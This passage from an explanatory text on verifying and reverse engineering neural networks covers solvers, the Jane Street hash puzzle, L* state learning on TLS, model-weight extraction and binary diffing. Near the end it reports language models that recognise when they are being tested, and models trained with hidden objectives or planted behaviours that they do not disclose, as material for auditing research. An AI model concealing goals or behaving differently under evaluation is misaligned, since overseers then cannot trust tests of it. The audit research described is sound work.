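| Match x to the first neuron's input | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| Match the second neuron's input to x | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, 0 | 0.5 |

All the constraints now hold, so x = 0.5 is a solution. The solver found it without splitting the problem into cases. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues split on a neuron only after the solver had repaired it five times.

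The method was tested on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks were meant to replace a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes, and together they take up less than 3 megabytes. Each receives five measurements, such as the distance to another aircraft, and scores five possible instructions, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict".

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with five existing solvers on eight simple questions, with a four-hour limit for each. The best of the five, Gurobi, answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds.

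They then proved a safety property for 42 of the networks, that the system never announces "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead under specified conditions. Each proof took about 11 minutes on average. For a different property, the solver took 11 hours to find a counterexample, an input on which a network's output differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy. The solver could not settle one property within the time limit.

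Katz and colleagues didn't claim a strict guarantee for these proofs, because they used floating-point arithmetic for speed. This introduces rounding errors, which they monitored.

### Why no solver is always fast

Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. A proposed input is easy to check by running the network on it, but nobody knows a method that always finds a solution quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

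The proof builds networks out of logic puzzles. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or c", and the task is to choose which variables are true so that every clause holds. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one neuron can evaluate a clause:

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

If all three are false, this is 1 − 1 = 0. If one is true, it is 1 − 0 = 1, and it stays at 1 if more are true because ReLU cuts off the negative sum. For "not a", the network uses 1 − a instead of a. The last layer adds up the clause values, so with 50 clauses the output can reach 50 only if the puzzle has a solution. A few more neurons rule out false solutions that use inputs such as 0.5. A fast method for all ReLU networks would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, along with thousands of other problems for which people have sought fast methods for decades.

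This limit is milder than the one Turing found for programs. If a question about a ReLU network is made up of linear conditions, trying every combination of active and inactive neurons will always answer it eventually, though this may take too long to be practical.

The result concerns the worst case, which trained networks may not reach. On the ACAS Xu networks, the deepest chain of nested splits averaged at most 69 of the 300 neurons for each property tested. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the approach to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

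### Propagating bounds

Most current tools save time by working out the range of each neuron before they split anything. Take a network with two neurons:

ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 2)

Suppose x is between 0 and 4, and the analyst wants to prove that the output is always positive. The first neuron's sum is between 1 and 5, so it is always active and its output has the same range. The second neuron's sum is between −2 and 2, so its output is between 0 and 2. From these ranges, the smallest possible difference seems to be 1 − 2 = −1, so they don't prove that the output is always positive.

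That bound is too pessimistic because it would require x to be 0 in the first neuron and 4 in the second at the same time. A tool can avoid this by keeping x in the formula. For x between 0 and 4, ReLU(x − 2) never rises above x/2, the straight line between its values at x = 0 and x = 4. The output is therefore at least (x + 1) − x/2 = 1 + x/2. This is at least 1, which completes the proof.

The tool could also split on the second neuron:

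| Case | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive, x from 0 to 2 | 1 to 3 | 0 | 1 to 3 |
| Active, x from 2 to 4 | 3 to 5 | 0 to 2 | 1 to 5 |

Both cases give a positive output. The output never exceeds 3, so the bound of 5 is still loose, but the proof doesn't need a tight bound.

Larger networks usually need both bounds and splitting, a combination called branch and bound. The tool calculates bounds, splits on a neuron if they are inconclusive, and recalculates the bounds for each half. Splitting on one neuron often narrows the ranges of many others. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the neurons, the bounds determined whether each of the rest was active.

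### How large a network the tools can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 tools on identical questions. Each question consists of a network, a range of inputs and a condition on the output, and the tool must prove that the condition holds or find an input that breaks it. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The field is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) counted eight teams the year before.

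The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses bound propagation with branch and bound, as did the other top tools. In the main track it settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions. Second place, with 3,108, went to a tool that its makers had created with the coding agent Claude Code in two months. These are some of the winner's results:

| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 80 | 80 |
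| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| Image classifier VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

Three tools now answer all 186 ACAS Xu questions, including those that were too hard for Reluplex in 2017, with a limit of about two minutes per question.

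The number of parameters is a surprisingly poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 has more parameters than GPT-2 small, yet the winner did better on it than on transformers a thousandth of its size. The size of the input range matters a great deal, and in some of the VGG16 questions only one pixel could change. Transformers are also harder to bound because attention multiplies activations together. The vision transformers in the competition had only two or three layers, and their designers had already replaced layer normalisation with something easier to analyse.

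A tool called ACT reported proving all 200 vision transformer questions. Ladner and colleagues gave it full marks, and no other tool found a counterexample to any of them, but the proofs could still be wrong. The benchmark's creators had removed most questions with a known counterexample, so it is poor at exposing false proofs. ACT also gave ten answers elsewhere that counted as incorrect. Another benchmark avoids the problem by turning 3-SAT puzzles with known solutions into networks, much as the NP-completeness proof does. Four tools got all 100 of those right.

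The sentence classifiers are the closest the competition came to language models, but large models are still far out of reach. In these classifiers, a language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, which a much smaller network then classifies. The tools verified only the smaller network. To verify a chatbot, the analyst would also have to write down the condition to prove, and nobody knows how to express "the answer is honest" as a linear condition on the output, as one can with "the score for 'stop' stays above the score for 'go'".

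### Explanations that shorten a proof

A verifier's proof can be correct without helping anyone understand the network, since it may consist of a million cases checked separately. Some researchers instead start with an explanation of the network and use it to shorten the proof.

A computer could prove that the small network agrees with `check` on every 32-bit integer by running it on all 4.3 billion of them. Someone who understands the network's three neurons needs only three cases: for inputs up to 6, no neuron is active; at 7, the output is 1; and from 8 upwards, the neurons' contributions cancel.

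Someone who had noticed only the first case could guarantee the right answer on just seven inputs without running the rest. A better explanation therefore gives a stronger guarantee for the same work.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) applied this idea to transformers with one attention layer and no MLP layers that had learned to output the largest of several numbers. A program called a verifier takes a model's weights and an explanation of how the model works, and calculates an accuracy that the model is certain to reach.

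A model that takes four numbers from 0 to 63 has 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. If the explanation is that its attention head finds the largest number and copies it, the verifier can check much of that explanation from a table of attention scores between pairs of numbers, which has only 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries.

Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding leads to shorter proofs. The guarantee can also test the explanation, because an explanation that omits something important gives a weak guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that this test works no matter how researchers arrived at the explanation, and lists Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) as later work using the method.

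The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. An explanation never matches a trained model exactly, and a proof must cover the worst case, in which every small deviation does as much harm as possible. Suppose the correct answer leads by 0.8 and ten leftover terms can each change that lead by up to 0.1 in either direction. The terms mostly cancel in practice, and the model is nearly always right, but the proof fails because together they could reduce the lead by 1.0. In a deep network, such errors would build up from layer to layer.

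The method is therefore far from being usable on language models. Gross and colleagues report that they could only slightly shorten the part of the proof about what the head copies, and that they learned nothing fundamentally new about the models from the proofs. They suggest replacing the worst case with an estimate of the typical case, which would make the method more practical but remove the strict guarantee.

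### The Jane Street hash puzzle

Jane Street set an earlier puzzle before it published the shuffled network that Park restored, and solvers of the earlier one used nearly every method described so far. The firm published a network with all its weights, one example input ("vegetable dog", which gave 0) and a hint to start with the last two layers. Almost every input gave 0. The firm's account follows Alex, a university student who solved the puzzle.

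Alex began by plotting the weights of the last layer. They were all whole numbers, which training would almost never produce, so somebody had built the network by hand, presumably to carry out a particular calculation. It had about 2,500 linear layers, or 2,721 by the count in *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), another solver's write-up.

Next came static analysis of the last two layers. For each of 16 bytes, they computed this, where v is the byte that arrives from the earlier layers and t is a number stored in the weights:

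ReLU(v − t − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − t) + ReLU(v − t + 1)

For whole numbers, the result is 1 if v equals t and 0 otherwise. With v = 3x and t = 21, this is the small network used throughout these sections. The final layer added up the 16 results and subtracted 15, so the output was positive only if all 16 bytes matched. Alex could read the 16 target bytes directly from the weights, but he didn't yet know which input would produce them. Gradients didn't help, because the firm had designed the network to make searching backwards from the output fail.

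He then tried to trace the data flow through the earlier layers by hand. After hours of looking for recognisable circuits, he gave up and turned to a solver. He translated the network into an integer linear program, a set of linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU got an extra variable to record whether its input was negative. The solver ran for a long time without finishing.

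So Alex simplified the network, using much the same techniques as an optimising compiler:

- If a neuron only copied one earlier neuron, he merged the two. In about 1,500 of the layers, 80% of the neurons did nothing else.
- If a neuron's sum could never be negative, he removed its ReLU and passed its inputs straight to the next layer.
- If two neurons in a layer had exactly the same inputs, he kept one.

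This cut the network from about 2 million neurons to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish.

Bound propagation helped more. Alex worked out the largest value each neuron could reach, one layer at a time, and found that many neurons could only be 0 or 1. He then switched to a SAT solver, with one true-or-false variable for each value that each neuron could take, 200,000 in all. After a day the solver had reduced these to 20,000, but it got no further.

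Alex then stopped analysing the network and thought about its designer. A puzzle has to have a solution, but every kind of search had failed to find this one's. That suggested a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse, such as a hash. He returned to a plot of the layer sizes and saw a pattern of 48 layers that repeated 32 times. He asked ChatGPT which common hash functions use 32 blocks of computation and found that nearly all of them do. The pattern was therefore a beacon for hashes in general, but it didn't identify a specific one.

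To find out which hash it was, he gave the network some text, computed several hashes of the same text with ordinary software, and compared them with the activations just before the equality test. Only MD5 matched. A practitioner interviewed by Votipka and colleagues had identified Blowfish in much the same way. The length of the target was another clue, since an MD5 hash is 16 bytes long, while SHA-1 and SHA-256 produce 20 and 32 bytes.

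Then Alex noticed that the network gave the wrong hash for texts longer than 32 characters. If the flaw was deliberate, it might be a way to reverse the calculation. He had Google's Gemini write an ordinary MD5 program, recorded the values of its variables as it ran, and searched each of the network's 32 blocks for neurons with the same values. From this dynamic analysis he learned which neurons held which variable, so he could follow a long text through the blocks until the network's calculation diverged from the program's.

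The cause was in the first seven layers. MD5 measures the text's length in bits and stores it across several bytes, each of which can hold at most 255. A length of 384 should be stored as 128, 1, 0, 0, because 384 = 128 + 1 × 256. The network stored it as 384, 0, 0, 0. Alex worked out how the error affected the later blocks and wrote a version of MD5 that reproduced it, but this version was no easier to reverse. After two days on the bug, he sent his findings to Jane Street, which replied that the bug was an accident.

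The only option left was to guess. Nobody can run MD5 backwards, but a computer can hash millions of candidate texts and compare each result with the target. The puzzle contained small hints that the answer was two lowercase English words separated by a space, like "vegetable dog". Alex had already tried this with the 10,000 most common words, but that list was too short, and a longer one worked. According to the other solver's write-up, the answer is "bitter lesson", after an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton.

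Several of these steps worked because a person had designed the network. The merging worked so well because many weights were exactly 1 and many neurons were exact duplicates, whereas in a trained network they would at best be similar. The bounds were tight because the designer had used neurons as bits. Alex suspected a hash because he asked what a person would put into a puzzle, and he could match neurons to variables because MD5 is a published algorithm. The dictionary search relied on hints that someone had left. Reasoning about the designer's intentions also misled Alex for two days, when he mistook an accident for a clue.

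Integer programming and bound propagation apply to any ReLU network, whether or not a person designed it, but they weren't enough here. A trained network contains no hints about its answer, but it may still contain an algorithm that people can recognise. For example, researchers found that a small transformer trained on modular addition used Fourier transforms.

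## Learning a system from its answers alone

A constraint solver needs the code or the weights, and an analyst with only black-box access has neither. The outputs alone sometimes reveal a lot, including the weights of a small network, but Edward Moore proved in 1956 that there is a limit to what any method can learn from them.

### What a finite experiment can't settle

Moore considered machines with a finite number of internal states. Each input can move the machine to a different state, and the output depends only on its current state. In a vending machine, for example, the same button leads to a different state before and after someone inserts a coin. Moore showed that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, another machine would give identical outputs throughout the experiment but behave differently later. This is possible because the second machine can have enough extra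 states to count its inputs, copy the first machine until the experiment ends, and then do something else.

An analyst is likely to get a million zeros from `check`, but a function that always returns 0 would give the same results. Trying all 4.3 billion inputs would settle the question only for someone who knows, as we do from the source code, that `check` keeps no state between calls. An outsider can't rule out that it would start accepting everything on the five billionth call.

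The difficulty disappears if the analyst can reset the machine and knows an upper limit on its number of states. If two machines with at most n states each ever behave differently, they do so on some sequence of fewer than 2n inputs. The analyst can therefore, in principle, identify the machine by trying every such sequence.

In practice this can take far too long. Suppose `check` received x one bit at a time. A machine with 34 states could do the job, with one state for each number of correct bits so far, from 0 to 32, and one for inputs that already contain a wrong bit. Even an analyst who knows the machine has at most 34 states may have to try billions of inputs before finding the right one.

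### Angluin's algorithm

Dana Angluin's *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987) showed that the task becomes much easier when the learner can also have its conjectures checked. Her algorithm, L*, uses two kinds of query. A membership query returns the output after a particular sequence of inputs. An equivalence query tests whether a complete conjecture about the machine is right. If it isn't, the reply includes a counterexample, a sequence of inputs for which the conjecture predicts the wrong output.

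Take a lamp with one button, where the possible inputs are p (press the button) and w (wait a second). The lamp is on after an odd number of presses, but the learner doesn't know this. L* starts with the empty sequence as its only known state, and asks whether the lamp is on after that and after each single input:

| | Sequence | Lamp on? |
|---|---|---|
| Known state | (nothing) | 0 |
| One step further | p | 1 |
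| One step further | w | 0 |

This is the observation table. The row for p doesn't match the known state, so pressing the button must lead to a new one. In Angluin's terms, the table isn't closed. L* closes it by making p a known state and asking about the sequences one step beyond it:

| | Sequence | Lamp on? |
|---|---|---|
| Known state | (nothing) | 0 |
| Known state | p | 1 |
| One step further | w | 0 |
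| One step further | pp | 0 |
| One step further | pw | 1 |

Every row in the lower part now matches a known state, so L* can build a conjecture from the table. The conjectured machine has two states, pressing switches between them, and waiting changes nothing. The equivalence query confirms this, and L* stops, having made five membership queries.

Now suppose the lamp ignores every third press. It comes on with the first press, goes off with the second, stays off with the third and comes on again with the fourth. All five answers are the same as before, so L* makes the same conjecture, which is a small example of Moore's theorem. This time the equivalence query returns a counterexample, ppp, because the conjecture predicts that the lamp is on after three presses and it is off.

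L* adds ppp, along with its beginnings p and pp, to the known states. So far the rows for "nothing" and pp are identical, but one more press turns the lamp on in the first case and not in the second. They can't be the same state, so L* adds a column to tell them apart:

| Sequence | Lamp on now? | On after one more press? |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 |
| p | 1 | 0 |
| pp | 0 | 0 |
| ppp | 0 | 1 |

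There are three different rows, and the row for ppp is the same as the row for "nothing", so three presses return the lamp to its starting state. After L* fills in the remaining rows the same way, its next conjecture has three states and is correct.

The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* prove a limit on how many queries a later version of L* needs. For a machine with m states and k possible inputs, where the longest counterexample has length n, this version needs at most m conjectures and about m²(1 + k) + m·log n membership queries. For the 34-state version of `check`, that is fewer than 4,000 membership queries, compared with 4.3 billion combinations.

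But L*'s first conjecture for this machine would be that it rejects everything, and the only counterexample is the number 7 written in 32 bits. Whoever answers the equivalence query has to know that number already. L* is very efficient at turning counterexamples into a description of the machine, but it doesn't help find them.

### Learning how servers handle messages

With a real program, nobody can tell the analyst whether a conjecture is right, so the analyst has to test it. Testing can guarantee the result only if the analyst assumes a limit on the number of states. De Ruiter and Poll (2015), in *Protocol State Fuzzing of TLS Implementations*, used L* this way on software for TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic.

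A TLS connection starts with a handshake, in which the client (usually a browser) and the server exchange messages in a set order to agree on encryption keys. De Ruiter and Poll wrote a test harness that could send eight kinds of message in any order and classify the replies. They used LearnLib, an open-source library of learning algorithms whose developers are still extending it, according to *LearnLib 10 Years Later* (2025). LearnLib tested each conjecture with enough message sequences to guarantee that one that passed was correct, provided the server had at most two more states than L* had found.

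Allowing for more hidden states gets expensive quickly. With eight kinds of message, each additional state can multiply the number of test sequences by eight, so allowing for ten could take a billion times as many as allowing for none. De Ruiter and Poll saved a lot of work by noticing that once a server closes the connection, further messages make no difference. In one comparison, this reduced the number of tests from 68,578 to 4,126. Even so, testing the conjectures took more queries than forming them:

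| Server software | States | Queries to form conjectures | Queries to test them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA BSAFE for Java 6.1.1 | 6 | 392 | 517 | 18 min |
| GnuTLS 3.3.8 | 12 | 1,370 | 5,613 | 45 min |
| GnuTLS 3.3.12 | 7 | 456 | 1,347 | 9 min |
| RSA BSAFE for C 4.0.4 | 9 | 584 | 26,353 | 8 h 16 min |

The last program took so long because it left the connection open at the end of the protocol, which made the shortcut much less useful.

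The learned machines are small enough to draw on a page, and de Ruiter and Poll looked for anything superfluous. A correct server should have one route through the handshake to the exchange of data, and every wrong turn should end in an error. The first program in the table looks like that. In three of the nine implementations they tested, extra states or routes led them to new security flaws:

- In GnuTLS 3.3.8, there was a duplicate set of states that the server entered if it received a "heartbeat" message, which normally just checks that the other side is still there, during the handshake. The message erased the record that both sides use to check that nobody has tampered with the handshake.
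- Java's TLS library had a second route to the exchange of data. If the client left out the message announcing that it was switching to encryption, the server continued anyway and accepted unencrypted data. The programs at both ends would have believed the connection was secure.
- OpenSSL could end up using the same keys in both directions after an extra message of the same kind.

The developers fixed all three. The state machine learned from GnuTLS 3.3.12 is much smaller because it no longer has the duplicate states.

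These were mistakes in the order of messages, and the method can find little else. De Ruiter and Poll say it would have missed Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, because that involved the contents of a single message. It would also miss a deliberate back door that opens after the same message has arrived 100 times. Moore's theorem applies to such a machine, because it needs far more hidden states than anyone could practically test for.

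Every implementation produced a different machine, so a machine can also serve as a fingerprint for its implementation. Janssen (2021), in *Fingerprinting TLS Implementations Using Model Learning*, learned machines for over 200 versions of two TLS implementations to identify what a server is running. Other researchers have applied the method to protocols such as SSH, which people use to log in to remote computers, and to handheld card readers for online banking. They built a Lego robot to press the keys on one of those readers.

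All the earlier work on TLS took place in the laboratory. In *Towards Internet-Based State Learning of TLS State Machines*, Maehren, Erinola and colleagues (2025) tried state learning on live servers whose owners invite security research. A distant server may answer late, or several servers with different software may share one address, so the same messages can get different replies, which L* assumes never happens. When replies conflicted, Maehren and colleagues repeated the sequence seven times and kept the most common answer. They learned state machines for only 1,304 of 7,337 domains, which shows how much the method depends on consistent answers. On 11 domains an attacker could have bypassed the check against tampering with the handshake, and on two the server's reactions to malformed messages could have helped an attacker decrypt data.

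### State machines from recurrent networks

Recurrent networks, the standard networks for text before transformers, are a natural target for L*. They read one symbol at a time and update a list of numbers that serves as their memory, much as a state machine moves from state to state. In 2018, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, who later introduced RASP, used L* to extract state machines from recurrent networks.

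Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network. For equivalence queries, Weiss and colleagues grouped the network's possible memory contents into a small number of regions and compared the resulting rough machine with L*'s conjecture. Where the two disagreed, the researchers ran the network to see which was wrong. This method isn't strictly black-box, because answering equivalence queries requires seeing the network's activations. The extra access was worthwhile because the search for counterexamples found short inputs that some networks classified wrongly, even though those networks had made no mistakes on their training or test data.

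L* would be impractical on a language model even with unrestricted access, because its table needs a row for each combination of known state and possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 100 states would take five million rows, and describing a language model would take far more than 100 states.

### Copying a model by training on its outputs

Imitating a model is often easier than describing it. An analyst can send it many inputs, record the outputs, and train a new network on the pairs. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues showed that this worked against machine-learning services that let customers query a model but not download it.

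An analyst can recover the simplest models without training anything. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability. The analyst can undo the conversion, so each answer gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and constant. A model with one input x has two unknowns, the weight w and the constant b. If the sum is 1 when x = 0 and 4 when x = 1, then b = 1 and w = 3, so two queries recover the entire model. A model with a thousand inputs has 1,001 unknowns and takes 1,001 queries.

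*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways a copy can succeed, accuracy and fidelity. An accurate copy does the task about as well as the original, while a faithful copy gives the same output as the original on every input, including those the original gets wrong. Two models that each answer 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly will disagree on 20 of them if they have no mistakes in common.

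Somebody who wants a cheap substitute for a model needs accuracy, but a reverse engineer needs fidelity, meaning a copy that gives the same answers as the original, because the original's mistakes and odd behaviours are often what they are investigating. A copy trained on ordinary inputs is least likely to match the original on unusual ones. Even a perfect copy is another network that the analyst still has to interpret. It does help, because the analyst can use white-box methods on it, but what they find may not be true of the original.

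### Finding weights from changes in slope

An analyst can even recover the weights of a small ReLU network. The network's output is piecewise linear, and its slope changes exactly where a neuron switches on or off.

Take the small network ReLU(3x − 22) − 2·ReLU(3x − 21) + ReLU(3x − 20), and suppose the analyst can only query it. The output is 0.1 at x = 6.7 and 0.4 at 6.8, so the slope there is 3. It is 0.7 at 7.1 and 0.4 at 7.2, so the slope there is −3. The two lines are 3x − 20 and 22 − 3x, and they meet at x = 7, which is where the second neuron switches on. Doing the same for the rest of the network gives three such points:

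| Slope changes at | From | To | Change | Neuron responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20/3 | 0 | 3 | +3 | Third: 1 × 3 |
| 7 | 3 | −3 | −6 | Second: −2 × 3 |
| 22/3 | −3 | 0 | +3 | First: 1 × 3 |

Each change in slope is the neuron's input weight multiplied by its output weight. The analyst can't separate the two, so −2·ReLU(3x − 21) and −6·ReLU(x − 7) look the same from outside. This hardly matters, because they always contribute the same amount. (As with a gradient search, the analyst first has to find the narrow range where the output isn't flat.)

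A second ambiguity is more serious. The points in the table don't show whether a neuron is active above its point or below it. If all three neurons are the other way round, the network is:

ReLU(22 − 3x) − 2·ReLU(21 − 3x) + ReLU(20 − 3x)

This has the same output as the original for every x, including fractions, but the two networks work differently. In the original, activation patching showed that the third neuron alone accounts for why the network accepts 7 and not 6. In the reversed version, no single neuron accounts for it, and all three have to change. So an analyst who knew the output for every possible input still couldn't tell which explanation was right. This problem differs from the one in Moore's theorem, which is about not knowing what a system will do.

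Most networks are less symmetrical than this one, so reversing a neuron would change the output for some inputs. In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used changes in slope to recover networks with several layers. At each point where the slope changed, they compared how much it changed along different inputs, which gave them the relative sizes of one neuron's weights. Once they knew the first layer, they could calculate its outputs and continue with the next. They recovered a digit-recognition network with 100,000 weights from about three million queries, in under an hour. On every input, the copy's output was within about 0.00000003 of the original's.

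The slow part was working out each neuron's sign, because in the worst case it meant trying every combination of signs. In 2023, Canales-Martínez, Shamir and colleagues found a fast method and demonstrated it on an image classifier with 1.2 million weights. A year later, some of the same researchers showed how to recover weights from a network that reports only its final answer, without any scores.

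These methods don't work on commercial language models, for several reasons that Carlini and colleagues list. The analyst needs to change an input by tiny amounts to measure a slope, but a language model takes whole tokens. The methods also rely on ReLU neurons, which language models often don't use, and can't handle attention or layer normalisation. The models are also far larger, and the services that run them round the numbers they return.

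### The width of a language model

Carlini and colleagues therefore started at the other end, with the large matrix that converts the residual stream into a score for every token. The residual stream might contain a few thousand numbers (the model's width) and the vocabulary 100,000 tokens. All 100,000 scores are computed from those few thousand numbers.

Here is the idea with a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of two. Suppose the last layer turns the numbers (a, b) into the scores a, b, a + b and a − b. The analyst sees only the scores:

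| Prompt | Hidden from the analyst | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Third | (2, 3) | 2 | 3 | 5 | −1 |

The third row is twice the first plus three times the second, and every further row will also be a combination of those two. The number of rows needed to build all the others is the rank of the table. Here the rank is 2, so the width is 2. With a real model, the analyst collects rows until further ones add no new information. Because of rounding, each row still adds a little, so Carlini and colleagues looked for the point where the amount added suddenly drops to almost nothing.

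The estimated width was exactly right or off by one for five of the six open models tested, whose true widths are public. The exception was GPT-2 small, which has a width of 768 but was measured at 757. Further investigation showed that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

The analyst can also recover the last layer from the same table, except for the choice of hidden coordinates. In the example, the first two rows happen to contain the layer's weights. If the hidden numbers for those prompts had been different, the analyst would have obtained another matrix, which produces the same scores from hidden numbers expressed in different coordinates. The analyst can't tell from the outputs which matrix the model uses.

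Commercial services returned only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. But some also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, and Carlini and colleagues showed that the two features together were enough to reconstruct the full list of scores. OpenAI, whose terms forbid customers to reverse engineer its models, approved the extraction in advance. For less than $20, the researchers recovered the entire last layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. Finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo cost under $200. They estimated that extracting its whole last layer would cost under $2,000 but didn't do so, and they deleted the data they had collected. OpenAI and Google both changed their services to prevent the attack or make it more expensive.

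Carlini and colleagues describe their attack as the first to extract precise, nontrivial information from a production language model through queries. The attack didn't reveal much about how the models work, because it targets the last layer, which only translates results that earlier layers have already computed. It was useful mostly for finding a model's width, which gives a rough idea of the model's size when the company won't disclose it.

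### Timing and power

A system can also leak information through the way it runs, and security researchers call such leaks side channels. For example, a program that compares a password with the correct one byte by byte, stopping at the first difference, takes very slightly longer when the first byte is right. An attacker who can measure the time can therefore find the bytes one at a time, just as a fuzzer could once the comparison in `check` was split into four. Paul Kocher showed in 1996 that these timing differences could expose cryptographic keys, and a few years later he and colleagues showed that a chip's power consumption could too. Neural networks also have side channels. In 2019, Batina and colleagues recovered the weights of small networks from the electromagnetic signals of the microcontrollers running them, and Carlini and colleagues cite a 2020 result in which an attacker running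 code on the same server as a model could learn the sizes of all its hidden layers. Most side channels require the attacker to get close to the hardware, so they are a greater threat to models inside devices than to models in a data centre.

### The dispute over black-box audits

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that the black-box access outside auditors usually get isn't enough. They compare it to evaluating software without reading or changing the source code.

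Moore and `check` illustrate part of their case, which is that auditors have to guess which inputs matter and so are likely to miss hidden triggers and rare failures. Auditors also can't test the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the model may have refused, or a filter may have blocked a model that would have answered. The difference matters because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filter. Finally, a developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem.

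White-box access lets auditors search for failures with gradients, look for the mechanism behind a behaviour, and fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether it has dangerous abilities it doesn't normally show. Companies worry that such access would expose their weights. Casper and colleagues suggest a compromise in which auditors can run any analysis they like on the company's computers but can't copy the model.

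*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit but accepts that an auditor could need more, so the two papers disagree less than one might expect. It points out that black-box tests work on any kind of model and carry fewer risks than stronger forms of access. It also says that their results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That is true for the inputs the auditor tried, if the system treats an auditor like any other user. But some models recognise when they are being tested, and Anthropic had to suppress activations inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 to measure how this affected it.

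Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests because their software recognised the test and reduced pollution while it lasted. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust on ordinary roads and found much higher emissions, without seeing any code. Black-box testing revealed the problem once the conditions changed, but it didn't show the cause. Others later found the responsible code by analysing the firmware.

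Experiments on language models with planted faults partly support both sides. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the one that could only query the model failed. This suggests that the extra access helped, but only one team went without it, and that team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show which it needed.

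*AuditBench*, a larger experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues in 2026, had a different result. It gave an AI agent various tools to investigate 56 models with planted behaviours that they didn't disclose when asked. The agent did best with tools that generated varied prompts, and worse with those that looked at the model's internals. Petri, the auditing tool described earlier, also needs only conversations. It seems that current interpretability tools often add less to an audit than better questions do, at least when an AI agent is using them. Casper and colleagues' point about rare triggers still stands, because a planted behaviour that varied prompts can bring out isn't hidden the way 7 is in `check`.

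## Comparing two versions of a program or model

An analyst who already understands an older version of a system can save a lot of work by looking only at what changed. Programmers do this with `diff`, a tool that lists the lines that differ between two versions of the source code. Reverse engineers compare binaries, most often to study security patches. A company may say little about a flaw it fixes, but the changed code shows where the flaw was. Attackers can use this against people who haven't updated, and defenders can use it to check that the patch works. *Khaos* (2023), a study of how obfuscation affects binary diffing, lists other uses, such as detecting malware and copied code.

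### Matching functions

Diffing tools compare two binaries by matching functions in the old version to functions in the new one. Comparing them byte by byte rarely helps, because adding one instruction moves the code after it and changes the distances in many jumps and calls elsewhere. *Binary Diffing as a Network Alignment Problem via Belief Propagation* (2021) defines the task as finding the best one-to-one matching, judged by how similar the matched functions are and how well the matching lines up the two call graphs, which show which functions call which.

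BinDiff, the most-cited tool, identifies a function partly by its number of basic blocks, arrows between blocks, and calls. Suppose a stripped program has five functions, and a patch changes one of them:

| Function | Blocks, arrows, calls before | After | What settles the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 12, 3 | 9, 12, 3 | No other function has these counts |
| B | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | Its bytes are identical |
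| C | 4, 4, 0 | 4, 4, 0 | A calls it |
| D | 4, 4, 0 | 4, 4, 0 | E calls it |
| E | 5, 6, 1 | 7, 9, 1 | A calls it, and nothing else is left |

The tool first matches functions that have the same name, if the names survive, or the same hash of their bytes. Here this matches only B, because the other functions contain addresses that have changed. The tool then matches A by its counts, but C and D have the same counts. To tell them apart, it uses the matches it already has to identify neighbouring functions. A calls B, C and E in both versions, so of the two functions with the same counts, the one A calls must be C. The remaining function that A calls must be E, and the function that E calls must be D.

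Only E has changed shape. The tool matches the blocks inside E in much the same way and highlights the two left over. If those two blocks compare a length with a limit and return an error, the old version lacked that check, and the analyst has found the flaw.

*Match & Mend* (2025) describes a similar case in the PNG image library libpng, where the flaw and its fix each took up two blocks. The paper treats the unmatched blocks as an over-approximation of the patch, since some may differ for unrelated reasons.

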